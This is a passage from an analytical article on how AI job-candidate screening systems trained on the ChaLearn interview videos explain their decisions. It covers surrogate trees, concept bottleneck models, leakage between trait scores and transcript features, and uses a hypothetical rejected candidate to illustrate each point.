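A simpler version of Kaya and colleagues' system apparently took a weighted average of the two early interview predictions and used no traits. Its accuracy on the validation clips was 0.9172, compared with 0.9198 for the forest. They define accuracy as 1 minus the mean absolute error, which supports the simpler reading of the competition's formula. Using the forest therefore lowered the average error from 0.083 to 0.080, so the trait predictions can't have added much accuracy. The forest may still have relied on them, because when two inputs carry nearly the same information, a model can use either one and be about equally accurate.

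### What the tree's 94.2% measures

Kaya and colleagues trained the tree to predict the workers' interview labels, which they had also divided into high and low. They report 94.2% accuracy but do not say which clips they used to measure it. That figure would be hard to believe for new clips, because in the test by Escalante and colleagues, the full system matched these high-or-low labels for only 77.1% of test clips. The tree has far less information than the full system, since its only inputs are five high-or-low marks taken from the system's own predictions.

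The most likely explanation is that the team tested the tree on clips the forest had trained on. The forest had already seen the correct labels for those clips, so its trait predictions would have been unusually close to them. The team may instead have compared the tree's answers with the system's own interview scores, which would make 94.2% a measure of agreement, but the description fits the first explanation better. If the team did use training clips, the figure is weak evidence of how often the tree agrees with the system on a new candidate.

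Most test clips come from videos that also supplied training clips, so the same speakers appear in both sets. This overlap is unlikely to explain a gap of 17 percentage points. In the journal paper by Escalante and colleagues, BU-NKU's accuracy on the interview score was 0.9207 for test clips with the overlap and 0.9230 for those without it, so the system was not getting its accuracy by remembering speakers.

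If 94.2% did measure agreement on new clips, the tree and the system would disagree about 116 of the 2,000 test clips. When the two disagree, the text begins with a warning that the interview score and the traits "are not consistent" and that the candidate may be re-evaluated. This safeguard is sensible, but it only catches disagreements about the outcome. No warning appears if the forest rejects someone for her voice and the tree rejects her for low agreeableness.

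Kaya and colleagues also note that clips from the same video received very similar scores and exactly the same reasons, which they take as a sign of consistency. But a tree always gives the same reason for the same five marks, so the reasons would be just as consistent if the marks had no influence on the score.

### From a close fit to a reason

Both teams' explanations rest on the close fit between traits and interview scores. Written out in full, the argument is:

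1. The five trait scores predict the workers' interview scores very closely.
2. If a set of quantities predicts a score this closely, the score depends on those quantities.
3. The model learned to reproduce the interview scores, so its own score depends on the same quantities.
4. Therefore, a candidate's low trait score is a reason for the model's low interview score.

The evidence supports premise 1. Premise 3 is doubtful, because the model's reasons may differ from the workers'. An invented case shows that premise 2 is false.

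Suppose each clip makes one general impression on viewers, h, with a variance of 1 across clips. Each of the five trait scores is h plus its own random noise, with variance 0.1. The interview score is also h plus random noise, with variance 0.08. No trait affects the interview score.

Now fit a regression to predict the interview score from the five traits. Because the traits are equally noisy, the best prediction uses their average. Averaging cancels much of the noise and leaves a variance of 0.1 / 5 = 0.02, so the average has a total variance of 1.02. The interview score has a total variance of 1.08. The two share only h, so their covariance is 1, and the fit is:

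R² = 1² / (1.02 × 1.08) ≈ 0.91

This matches the published figure even though no trait score affects the interview score. Raising a clip's agreeableness score by 1 would not change its interview score, although the regression coefficient of about 0.20 for each trait suggests an increase of 0.20.

In the ChaLearn data, h could be the halo effect, since how much a worker likes a person overall could influence all six answers. Kaya and colleagues write that the interview label indicates "a positive or negative general impression".

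But the fit alone cannot show whether the workers made their choices first or judged the traits first. If they had judged the traits first, the traits would be real reasons for their choices.

With the raw votes, researchers could compute the trait scores from half of the workers and the interview scores from the other half. If much of the fit came from individual workers' likes and dislikes, R² would fall. The split would not remove the effect of a preference that most workers shared, such as one for attractive speakers.

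### How much one impression could account for

In the invented case, any two traits have a correlation of 1 / 1.1, or about 0.91, and each trait has a correlation of about 0.92 with the interview score. One can compare these values with the real data.

*I am empathetic and dutiful, and so will make a good salesman* (Malik, Dhillon and colleagues, 2022) reports that the real interview score is highly correlated with the traits. The BU-NKU slides allow a rough estimate of the correlation for agreeableness. When agreeableness was low, the interview variable was high in 19.8% of cases, and when agreeableness was high, the interview variable was low in 18.6%. The two were therefore on the same side of their averages about 81% of the time. If both follow a bell curve, as Malik and colleagues found the workers' scores roughly do, their correlation is about 0.82.

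That is lower than the 0.92 in the invented case. For the invented case to match it with the interview noise still at 0.08, the noise in each trait has to rise from 0.10 to about 0.37. The correlation between any two traits then falls to about 0.73, and R² falls from 0.91 to 0.86. Agreeableness was also the most informative trait in the tree, so the other traits' correlations with the interview score are probably no higher.

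On this estimate, a single impression could account for most, but not quite all, of the fit. It could produce the full 0.91 only if the interview score had almost no noise of its own (a variance of about 0.01), which seems too little for a score based on strangers' votes. The estimate is rough because the slides' percentages are for predicted agreeableness and may come from training clips.

There is also more direct evidence that the workers distinguished between the traits. Escalante and colleagues report that being female correlates at 0.207 with apparent extraversion and 0.169 with openness, but at −0.023 with agreeableness. If the trait scores were equally noisy measurements of one impression, these three correlations would be about the same. The scores therefore seem to combine a large shared impression with smaller differences specific to each trait.

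### Three answers about the most important trait

Different methods of analyzing the ChaLearn data give different answers about which trait matters most to the interview score. They ought to give the same answer if the data revealed how the score depended on the traits.

| Analysis | Traits used | Most important | Least important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression by Güçlütürk and colleagues | Workers' trait scores | Conscientiousness | Extraversion |
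| Tree by Kaya and colleagues | Predicted traits, marked high or low | Agreeableness | Openness |
| Regression by Malik and colleagues | Workers' trait scores | Emotional stability | Openness |

Part of the reason is that the analyses measure different things. Malik and colleagues' result for emotional stability concerns which trait best predicts the interview score on its own. A coefficient in Güçlütürk and colleagues' regression shows how much the score differs between clips that differ in one trait but match on the other four. When traits are correlated, the two analyses can rank them differently.

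In an invented example with three traits, emotional stability correlates at 0.85 with extraversion and 0.75 with conscientiousness. Extraversion and conscientiousness correlate at 0.65. All the scores are on the same scale.

| Trait | Correlation with the interview score | Coefficient in a joint regression |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional stability | 0.86 | 0.32 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Extraversion | 0.80 | 0.23 |

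Emotional stability is the best single predictor, but conscientiousness has the largest regression coefficient. These results are compatible because emotional stability overlaps heavily with extraversion, so the regression splits their shared predictive power between them. Conscientiousness overlaps less with the other traits.

This is further evidence against the pure one-impression case. If the traits all measured a single impression and differed only in noise, the least noisy trait would both predict best on its own and have the largest coefficient. In the published analyses, the trait that predicts best on its own is not the one with the largest coefficient. However, the difference may be small, and the two analyses may not have used exactly the same clips.

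Unlike the two regressions, the tree uses traits predicted by the forest, which may predict some traits better than others. Marking scores as high or low also discards information, since a score just above the average counts the same as one far above it. Kaya and colleagues tried using more than two levels, but the tree became less accurate. The tree's first question is the one whose answer is most informative about the interview label, so the tree is more like a search for the best single predictor than a joint regression.

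It is surprising that the agreeableness score predicted the interview label best, because Escalante and colleagues found agreeableness the hardest trait for the BU-NKU system to classify. One possible explanation is that the system did not detect what was specific to agreeableness, so its score mostly reflected the general impression. Such a score would predict the interview label well.

The reason a candidate gets can depend on the method used to produce it. Suppose she scores slightly below average on every trait. The regression by Güçlütürk and colleagues would probably give conscientiousness as a reason, the tree's sentence would begin with agreeableness, and an explainer based on the best single predictor would give emotional stability. If she took the reason as advice, she might try to look more organised in the first case, more authentic in the second and more relaxed in the third,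 although her clip and score were the same in all three.

### Explanation or summary

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that any surrogate explanation must be wrong in some cases, because if it matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original. If the explanation is wrong in one case out of ten, a user can't tell whether it is wrong in the case they have to decide. Rudin recommends making important decisions with models that people can understand directly.

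Defenders of surrogates can reply that a summary doesn't have to be right about everyone to be useful. An auditor reviewing a system that has scored 10,000 applicants would benefit from knowing that it rejects about 80% of those with low predicted agreeableness and about 19% of the rest, even if agreeableness plays no part in the calculation. The auditor could then investigate why. Rudin herself suggests calling such results summaries of predictions or trends, and dropping the words "due to" would resolve much of the dispute.

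Someone still has to measure how well a summary agrees with the model, and the result depends on who is included. Malik and colleagues trained a decision tree on the workers' trait scores, and it classified 99% of test clips correctly. But they had removed every clip with an interview score between 0.4 and 0.6, which left 5,007 of the 10,000. Mira's score of 0.47 falls in that range, as would the scores of most candidates near a cut-off of 0.50. A small error in the summary is most likely to change the answer for these candidates, so a company that reports agreement should report it separately for them.

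Even high agreement does not show that a surrogate uses the model's reasons. In the one-impression case, leaving any two of the five traits out of the regression lowers R² only from 0.91 to 0.90. A vendor that did not want to mention agreeableness could drop it and still report an excellent fit.

Researchers have deliberately built misleading surrogates of this kind. In *"How do I fool you?"*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) constructed explanations that closely matched a model's bail decisions but did not mention race or gender, which the model used. In a user study, these explanations led domain experts to trust a model they would otherwise have distrusted. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji and colleagues (2019) automated the search for simple rules that imitate an unfair model while appearing fair. A vendor could produce such a surrogate unintentionally by trying several and keeping the one whose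 reasons sound most acceptable.

The BU-NKU team could have partly adopted Rudin's alternative. If its tree really agreed with the forest on 94.2% of new clips, the team could have let the tree make the decision and lost little. The path through the tree would then have been the real basis of each rejection, although the five trait predictions at the start of the path would have been as hard to understand as before.

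## Trait scores through which the decision must pass

If the BU-NKU team had used its tree to make the decision, the system would have had a trait bottleneck, like the traits-only system that rejected Mira. In such a system, one model, g, turns the clip x into five trait scores, c = g(x), and a second model, f, turns those scores into the interview score, y = f(c). Two candidates with the same trait scores therefore always get the same interview score, even if their faces, voices and rooms differ.

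In the traits-only system, f is a weighted sum. One can check its stated reason, "low apparent agreeableness", by comparing Mira with a typical candidate who has 0.55 on every trait and therefore an interview score of 0.55. Mira's score is 0.4675, which is 0.0825 lower. Her agreeableness is 0.30 below the typical value and has a weight of 0.30, so it lowers her score by 0.09. Her slightly higher openness adds 0.0075, and her other traits make no difference. The stated reason is true of the last step, from traits to interview score, because the sum uses only traits and no other trait lowered her score.

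The account leaves out the first step, from the clip to an agreeableness score of 0.25. It also assumes that the score labelled "agreeableness" reflects only agreeableness, and whether that is true depends on how the developers trained the two models.

### Two bottlenecks for the ChaLearn data

*Personality Traits and Job Candidate Screening via Analyzing Facial Videos* (Bekhouche, Dornaika and colleagues, 2017) describes a trait bottleneck for the ChaLearn clips. The system measures image texture over the whole clip, and five support vector regressors each predict one trait from those measurements. A Gaussian process then predicts the interview score from the five trait scores. Roughly, it compares a candidate's scores with those of the training clips and gives the closest matches the most influence. It has no fixed weight for agreeableness that a recruiter could look up, and the effect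 of a low agreeableness score may depend on the candidate's other traits.

A bottleneck might reduce accuracy, since five numbers contain far less information than a clip. Malik and colleagues tested this by predicting interview scores both directly from a clip's words, sound or images and from trait scores that they had first predicted from the same material. In the table, accuracy for exact scores is 1 minus the mean absolute error, and accuracy for "high or low" is the share of clips that a model sorts correctly.

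| Material | Task | Directly | Through traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Exact score | 0.837 | 0.849 |
| Sound | Exact score | 0.880 | 0.895 |
| Images (best models) | Exact score | 0.910 | 0.91 |
| Words | High or low | 0.665 | 0.657 |
| Sound | High or low | 0.812 | 0.824 |
| Images (face blurred) | High or low | 0.829 | 0.85 |

Malik and colleagues conclude that predicting the decision through trait scores works better for images, words and sound. That is slightly too strong, since the best image models predict exact scores equally well either way, and the models that use words do worse with the traits on the high-or-low task. But the bottleneck clearly did little harm to accuracy here, and for sound it lowered the average error by about 12%.

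The gains were largest for weak models. A random forest that used the transcripts improved from 0.817 to 0.847, while the best video network did not improve. A plausible reason is that the second model averages out some of the errors in the five trait scores, which would help a noisy model most. This would happen if all five scores mostly reflect one general impression. In that case, we could infer little from the gain about whether the separate traits matter.

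Most of the remaining error seems to come from predicting the traits. When Malik and colleagues gave a decision tree the workers' own trait labels, its average error was 0.04, compared with 0.09 for the best predicted traits.

All these results again exclude the clips with interview scores between 0.4 and 0.6. If the scores in the full data follow a bell curve with an average distance of 0.118 from the mean, the remaining scores are about 0.19 from it on average. Always guessing the mean would then give an accuracy of about 0.81 on these clips, compared with 0.88 on the full test set. An accuracy of 0.837 would therefore be only slightly better than guessing the mean.

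Removing the candidates with middling interview scores probably also favours the bottleneck. People with very high or very low interview scores tend to be high or low on all five traits, so the trait scores summarise them well. Candidates near the middle are more often high on some traits and low on others, and something that no trait captures can determine which side of the cut-off they fall on.

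### Concept bottleneck models

Traits are one example of concepts that people can name. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied the general design on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays through ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space. The other was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs through 112 attributes, such as wing colour. They compared three ways to train the two models:

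- **Independent:** g learns to predict the concepts, and f learns to predict the outcome from the true concept labels.
- **Sequential:** g learns the concepts first, and f then learns from g's predictions.
- **Joint:** g and f learn together, by minimising (outcome error) + λ × (concept error). A small λ lets the system sacrifice accurate concepts for a better outcome score.

| Training | Error in X-ray grade (scale 0 to 3) | Birds misidentified |
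|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| No concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck cost nothing on X-rays, but it made bird identification less accurate, especially when the developers trained g and f separately.

Koh and colleagues also tried reading concepts out of an ordinary X-ray model after training, much as the add-on system does with traits. These readings correlated with the true concepts at 0.72 on average, compared with 0.84 in the bottleneck models. Even an accurate reading would not have shown how to change what the model computes about one concept without changing anything else.

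In a bottleneck model, someone can change the scores that the decision depends on. Koh and colleagues simulated a radiologist who corrects the model's mistakes about individual concepts. Correcting two of the ten concepts lowered the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

A recruiter could do the same for Mira, and a smaller correction than the earlier one to 0.55 would be enough. If new raters put her agreeableness at 0.40, her interview score becomes 0.5125 and she gets an interview. The engineer can also work out how far each trait would have to rise if the others stayed the same:

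| Trait | Mira's score | Score that would get her an interview |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Emotional stability | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Openness | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| Extraversion | 0.55 | 0.88 |

A small rise in conscientiousness would have helped her just as much as a small rise in agreeableness. The sentence singles out agreeableness because hers is low compared with other candidates', so it depends on an unstated comparison.

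These changes concern numbers inside the model. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that grades arthritis partly by swelling. Correcting its swelling score can make the grade more accurate, even though causing a knee to swell would not give the patient arthritis. Similarly, the calculation for Mira does not predict what would happen if she behaved more warmly, which might change several trait scores at once.

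### How other information gets into a trait score

All this assumes that the score labelled "agreeableness" carries no other information that affects the decision. When it does carry such information, researchers call this leakage. An invented example shows how joint training can produce it:

1. The crowd workers prefer people filmed in an office to people filmed in a bedroom, even when they rate their traits the same.
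2. Joint training rewards the system for predicting this preference, but f receives only the five trait scores, and none of them is for the room.
3. The first model starts giving people in offices an agreeableness score with an even second decimal, such as 0.24, and people in bedrooms one with an odd second decimal, such as 0.25. This changes each score by at most 0.01, so it barely affects how accurately the system predicts agreeableness.
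4. The second model learns to add 0.04 when the second decimal is even.

Mira recorded her clip in a bedroom. Her agreeableness is 0.25, her interview score is 0.4675, and the system rejects her. If she had behaved the same way in an office, her agreeableness might have been 0.24. The weighted sum would then be 0.4645, but f would add 0.04, and the resulting score of 0.5045 would get her an interview. The system still prints "low apparent agreeableness", even though the room made the difference.

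Raising her score to 0.55 inside the system would get her an interview, so it would not expose the problem. Corrections can also go wrong. If the new raters put her at 0.40, f gives her 0.5525 because it associates the even decimal with an office, although she is still in her bedroom.

A real network would be more likely to spread small shifts over several scores than to use decimals as a code. Both are possible because the trait labels fix each score only approximately, so small differences can carry other information.

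Sequential training removes the reward for building such a code, because g learns only to predict traits, but leakage can still happen by accident. If g gives slightly lower scores in dim rooms, where faces are harder to see, f can learn to use that pattern. With independent training, f learns from the workers' labels instead of g's scores, so it cannot learn this pattern. The dim room then affects the decision only through ordinary error in the trait score.

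### Experiments that found leakage

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage on the knee X-rays by training models with only one of the ten concepts and comparing them with a model that received the concept's true value. A single concept gives little information about the grade, so a model that relied only on it should make large errors.

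| Model | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The jointly trained models did almost as well with one concept as with ten, and much better than a model given that concept's true value. Their single number must have carried other information about the X-ray. The separately trained models had errors close to those of the model given the true value. Independently trained models sometimes beat that model by up to 0.05, so a small gap is not good evidence of leakage, but the joint models beat it by 0.11 to 0.36.

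*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used artificial data in which the concepts were designed to give no information about the outcome. A model that received g's graded scores was still highly accurate. When the researchers reduced each score to a yes or no, accuracy fell to nearly 0.5, the level expected with uninformative concepts.

Reducing scores in this way would also break the invented code, because 0.24 and 0.25 both become "low". But Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that natural fixes for leakage do not fully work, and they suspect that leakage may occur whatever form the concepts take. Even with yes-or-no marks, a jointly trained system could move a borderline candidate from "low" to "high" because of her room. Yes-or-no marks also discard information, as in the BU-NKU tree.

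### Measuring and reducing leakage

A simple measure of leakage asks whether a model is more accurate than its concepts should allow. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines it as

Λ = max(accuracy of the model − best possible accuracy from the true concepts, 0)

If the true traits allow at most 80% accuracy and a model reaches 86%, Λ is 6 percentage points. But a value of 0 does not rule out leakage. In the experiment by Margeloiu and colleagues, the joint model with all ten concepts had a larger error than prediction from the true concepts, although the one-concept tests had shown that joint training causes leakage. Errors in predicting the concepts had hidden the advantage from leakage.

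The ChaLearn data would have the same problem, because the workers' trait labels predict the interview score so well that no current system is likely to beat them, with or without leakage. A better test would be to train the system on a single trait, such as openness, and check whether it predicts the interview score better than the workers' openness labels do.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) extends this idea to the whole bottleneck. The researchers rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the outcome. Starting from the weakest, they train one simple classifier on the true values and another on the predicted values, and compare their F1 scores, a measure of classification accuracy. If the predicted values of concepts that should be useless improve classification more than the true values do, the predictions contain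 information about something other than those concepts. In one example, a model encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because this helps it classify a person as male.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports two other measures, both from information theory, for four designs. Concept-task leakage is how much more information a predicted concept carries about the outcome than its true value does. Interconcept leakage compares pairs of concepts: it is the extra information that one prediction gives about another, beyond what the true value of one concept reveals about the other. Both are 0 when the predictions contain no information beyond the concepts.

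| Design | Concept-task leakage | Interconcept leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
| Concept embedding (a list of numbers per concept) | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

These values come from one training run per design, so the smaller differences may not be reliable. According to *Measuring What Matters*, the energy-based design has low leakage because its decision does not depend on its concepts, as in the add-on system. The model predicts the outcome from the image instead. A vendor that reports low leakage therefore also has to show that changing a trait score changes the decision.

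Separate training is the easiest remedy to apply. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes independent training as the best way to preserve what the concepts mean to people. The drawback is that f learns from correct labels but must then use g's imperfect predictions. The paper presents sequential training as a compromise because it avoids this mismatch and still limits leakage.

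Another remedy is to add the missing concepts. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, identify an insufficient set of concepts as one cause of leakage. In Mira's case, the developers could add a sixth score for the room. Her agreeableness score would then no longer need to carry information about the room, and the stated reason would be "filmed in a bedroom". Few companies would want to give that reason, so they might stop using the room in their decisions.

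*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues against eliminating leakage. This view is defensible when the concepts are incomplete and the aim is accuracy, since the extra information can prevent mistakes. The case is much weaker when the concept appears in a sentence that tells someone why a company rejected her.

### When the clip also affects the decision directly

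If five traits are not enough, developers can also give f the clip, so that y = f(c, x). The BU-NKU forest seems to have mixed the two routes in a similar way. "Low apparent agreeableness" can then be a real reason for a low score but explain only part of it, and it helps to know how large that part is.

Suppose a mixed system computes

score = 0.4·T + 0.6·D

where T is the weighted sum of the traits and D is a score computed directly from the clip. The typical candidate has 0.55 for both. Mira has T = 0.4675 and D = 0.43, so her score is 0.445, which is 0.105 below the typical score. An engineer can divide the gap in two steps:

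1. Keep Mira's clip but use the typical candidate's trait scores. The score rises to 0.478, so the effect through the traits is 0.033.
2. Replace the clip as well. The score rises to 0.55, so the direct effect is 0.072.

The traits account for 31% of the gap. Mira's low agreeableness lowered her score, but correcting all her traits would still leave her below the cut-off of 0.50. Correcting only the direct part would bring her to 0.517 and get her an interview. A sentence that mentions only agreeableness would be true but would mislead her about what she needed to dispute.

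The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The comparison is appropriate.** Another reference candidate would give other percentages.
- **The two routes add up.** Suppose a system deducts 0.10 only from people who have low agreeableness *and* sit in a bedroom. Changing either one removes the whole deduction, so whichever the engineer changes first gets all the credit. Reporting both orders would reveal this.
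- **The trait scores do not leak.** If agreeableness carries information about the room, some of the room's effect counts as an effect of the traits.
- **The direct route does not judge the same traits again.** Koh and colleagues warn that a direct connection may implicitly reason about a concept that is also in the bottleneck. D might be low because Mira looks unfriendly, in which case 31% understates the role of her apparent agreeableness.

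An engineer can combine one candidate's traits with another's clip inside a model, but nobody can do this with the crowd workers. Splitting the workers' decisions in the same way from their labels would require assuming that nothing else influenced both their trait ratings and their choice of whom to invite. A halo effect would violate that assumption.

### Which parts of the clip change a trait score

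The trait scores need explaining whichever route the decision takes. Researchers have tried to explain them by finding the parts of a clip that affect them. *Visualizing Apparent Personality Analysis with Deep Residual Networks* (Güçlütürk, Güçlü and colleagues, 2017), the masking study by the group behind the competition baseline, examined a network that had come third in the 2016 competition. Its accuracy was 0.9109, compared with the winner's 0.9129.

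The researchers first moved a small grey square across one frame of each clip and measured how much the five trait scores changed. The face usually had the largest effect, though the part of the face that mattered varied from clip to clip. Background objects sometimes had an effect too, but a smaller one. The researchers then covered six whole regions one at a time and tested whether each trait score changed on average across the test clips.

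| Trait score | Regions that changed it when covered |
|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Skin, eyes, hair, nose |
| Conscientiousness | Background, skin, nose |
| Extraversion | Background, hair, nose |
| Emotional stability (labelled neuroticism) | Mouth, eyes, hair, nose |
| Openness | Mouth, eyes, hair |

Covering the background, which here includes the speaker's clothes, arms and hands, did not significantly change agreeableness scores. Mira's room could still have lowered her score, because the test averages over clips. If covering the background raised some people's agreeableness scores and lowered others', the average change could be close to zero.

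Güçlütürk and colleagues also removed narrow frequency bands between 50 and 3,000 Hz from the audio. Many bands affected the scores for agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability, while only low frequencies affected those for extraversion and openness. They suggest that the network judged extraversion and openness mostly by how people pronounced vowels, and may have relied more on the images for those two traits.

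They also blended the faces from the 100 clips with the highest predicted score on each trait, and did the same for the lowest. On every trait, the high-scoring faces were brighter, more colourful and more positive in expression. When they blended men and women together, the high-scoring faces also looked more female. These pictures show only correlation, but they suggest that good lighting could raise a person's trait scores.

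Ventura, Masip and Lapedriza (2017), in *Interpreting CNN Models for Apparent Personality Trait Regression*, studied the images-only part of the network that won in 2016. They altered its last layers to map the image regions that contributed most to each trait score. On average, 76% of the strongest area lay inside the face. A network they retrained on cropped faces was slightly more accurate than one trained on whole frames (0.912 compared with 0.909), so the face alone is enough to match the accuracy of the whole frame.

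A model may also be able to predict personality scores from the body alone. When Malik and colleagues blurred the faces, one of their image models predicted agreeableness with an accuracy of 0.902, compared with 0.893 for the same type of model using the face. The face and the rest of the picture evidently carry much of the same information. Two systems could therefore give Mira the same agreeableness score, one because of her face and the other because of her posture and clothes.

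Ventura and colleagues found no significant differences between the face maps for the five traits, which all centred on the eyes and mouth. Güçlütürk and colleagues did find differences between traits, but they used a different network and a different method. They covered regions to test their effect, whereas the face maps show where the network's internal signals were strongest in the 50 highest-scoring images for each trait. If the maps are right, though, "low agreeableness" and "low conscientiousness" may be two names for much the same response to a face.

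Facial expressions would be easier to understand, but they probably explain little by themselves. Ventura and colleagues compared the network's internal units with 17 facial movements and found matches above chance for three of them. The clearest were for pulling the corners of the lips up or down, roughly a smile and a frown, and even these matched in only 10 of 50 images. A simple model that predicted the traits from the 17 movements alone had an accuracy of 0.886. Always guessing the average gets 0.88 on the interview score and probably about the same on the traits.

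Researchers can check whether a model identifies a concept from the relevant part of a bird photograph. Margeloiu and colleagues found that a model's prediction of "leg colour" did not depend on the legs and that its prediction of "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, even with independent training. They caution that the mapping methods may partly explain these results. Researchers cannot make the same check for agreeableness, because no specific part of a clip is the right place to find it.

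### Whether a bottleneck only postpones the explanation

A sceptic could say that a bottleneck explains only the easy step, which is multiplying five trait scores by five weights. On this view, it doesn't explain how a network gets from pixels and sound to an agreeableness score of 0.25, which is about as hard to understand as how it would get straight from the clip to an interview score of 0.47.

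The best reply is that dividing the calculation lets people check each part separately. A radiologist who reads "severe arthritis because of a bone spur" can look at the X-ray, see that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image, and correct the model without knowing how the network detected it. Explanations between people also stop somewhere, usually at a claim the listener can check.

Koh and colleagues recommend bottlenecks for settings like medicine, where standard concepts often define the task. Radiologists use the ten knee concepts to grade arthritis, so a correct concept brings the model closer to the correct grade. There is no comparable rule for deciding who deserves an interview from five traits. Trait scores also can't be checked against anything physical, as a knee concept can be checked against the bone. A recruiter who doubts the score of 0.25 can only ask more strangers for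 their impressions, and the 12 people whom the ChaLearn organisers asked to judge the same pairs often disagreed.

Bottlenecks can also help when the training data contain a misleading pattern. Koh and colleagues trained models on pictures in which each bird species always appeared in front of one kind of background, then tested them with the backgrounds switched. The ordinary model got 63% wrong, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. Each wing colour occurs in many species, and therefore in front of many backgrounds, so g was less likely to associate a colour with a background. A trait bottleneck would not protect against a misleading pattern if the crowd workers found people in bedrooms less agreeable. The room would then affect the agreeableness labels, and g would learn that effect even without leakage.

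The reply therefore helps a candidate contest a decision more than it helps her understand an impression. A company could train f on the raters' labels, publish its weights and send every candidate her five scores. Mira could then check the arithmetic and ask for a new rating of the trait that kept her from getting the interview, but nobody could tell her with any confidence what in her fifteen seconds of video had produced the old rating.

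## Words from the transcript as reasons

A recruiter can play the recording to check whether Mira said "I hated that job", but the recording doesn't show whether saying it lowered her score. Because a recruiter can check the phrase this way, it may look like a better reason than a trait score.

A transcript can have three roles in a screening system:

- **Input:** the scoring model receives the words themselves.
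- **Source of measurements:** software computes numbers from the words, such as how many there are, and the model receives only the numbers.
- **Evidence for the reader:** the explanation quotes some of the words to the recruiter.

A system can quote a transcript as the reason for a score without having used those words to compute it. For example, it could compute Mira's 0.47 from pixels and sound, then search her transcript for something negative to print. A quotation is a faithful reason only if the model received those words and they changed its output. If the model received only a word count, Mira could have said "I loved that job" and got the same score.

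### How little the words added in 2017

The researchers tested the 2017 baselines with and without transcripts, which gives an idea of how much a quotation could have explained. Escalante and colleagues describe two text models. One counted how often each of 5,000 common words occurred. The other used a neural network trained on books to turn each sentence into a list of 4,800 numbers, called a skip-thought vector, and averaged the vectors over the transcript. In both cases, a linear model then predicted the scores.

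| Input | Accuracy on the interview score | Reduction in error from always guessing the average |
|---|---|---|
| None (always the average) | 0.8817 | 0% |
| Word counts | 0.8845 | 2% |
| Sentence vectors | 0.8865 | 4% |
| Sound | 0.9032 | 18% |
| Images | 0.9076 | 22% |
| Sound and images | 0.9159 | 29% |
| Sound, images and sentence vectors | 0.9162 | 29% |

Adding the words to the sound and images lowered the average error from 0.0841 to 0.0838. Escalante and colleagues write that adding more kinds of input consistently improved the predictions, but accuracy for openness was 0.9111 with and without the words.

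This doesn't show that words reveal little about people. The transcripts average fewer than 40 words, and the text models were simple by later standards. When the researchers combined the three inputs, they trained only the last layer of the network, so the sound and image parts could not adapt to the text. The crowd workers also heard what people said, which may have influenced them in ways these models didn't capture.

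A small gain in accuracy doesn't prove that the words had little influence on each score, either. Suppose adding the words moved half the predictions 0.02 closer to the workers' scores and the other half 0.02 further away. The accuracy would stay the same, even though every candidate's score had changed. A quotation could therefore have been a reason for some of the combined baseline's scores, but someone would have had to test this for each candidate.

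The winning BU-NKU system used no transcript, so no quotation could have been a faithful reason for its scores. ROCHCI was the only one of the four prize submissions to use the transcripts, and it used only terms its team picked by hand. A quotation containing one of those terms might have explained its score. Any other quotation could at best have explained why the crowd workers liked or disliked the speaker.

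### The TUD report

The TUD team took measurements from the transcripts. In *Human-Explainable Features for Job Candidate Screening Prediction*, Wicaksana and Liem note that tests of general mental ability predict job suitability better than personality does. They had no such tests for the speakers, but thought that difficult words might indirectly indicate ability.

The system made four predictions of the interview score and averaged them. The first used facial expressions, and the second used how much the face moved. The third used eight readability indices, which are formulas that estimate how hard a text is to read, mostly from the length of its words and sentences. The fourth used the total number of words and the number of different words.

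For each prediction, the system applied principal component analysis, which replaces overlapping measurements with a smaller number of combinations. The team kept enough combinations to preserve 90% of the variation. A linear regression on these combinations then gave the prediction.

The report that put a speaker's 47 words at the 62nd percentile also notes that a higher count typically leads to a higher score. Some invented numbers show the calculation behind this line:

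1. If word counts follow a bell curve, the 62nd percentile is about 0.3 standard deviations above the average. Suppose the number of different words is also 0.3 above.
2. The two counts overlap heavily in short clips. If their correlation is at least 0.8 and both are on the same scale, a single combination preserves 90% of the variation. Its value is (0.3 + 0.3) / √2 = 0.42.
3. With a coefficient of 0.02, this raises the fourth prediction by 0.42 × 0.02 = 0.0084.
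4. Averaging the four predictions divides the effect by four, so the final score rises by about 0.002.

The line therefore describes the model accurately, and an engineer can trace it to the score. But the report gives the direction of the effect without its size, so a recruiter could easily think the 62nd percentile matters more than it does. Because of the second step, the model also can't separate talking more from using more varied words.

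Wicaksana and Liem had not tested the psychological validity of their measurements, so they gave percentiles instead of treating the numbers as absolute signs of suitability. They also warned that several readability indices were designed for longer texts. In addition, a transcriber decides where a spoken sentence ends, so a few extra full stops could make the same speech look simpler.

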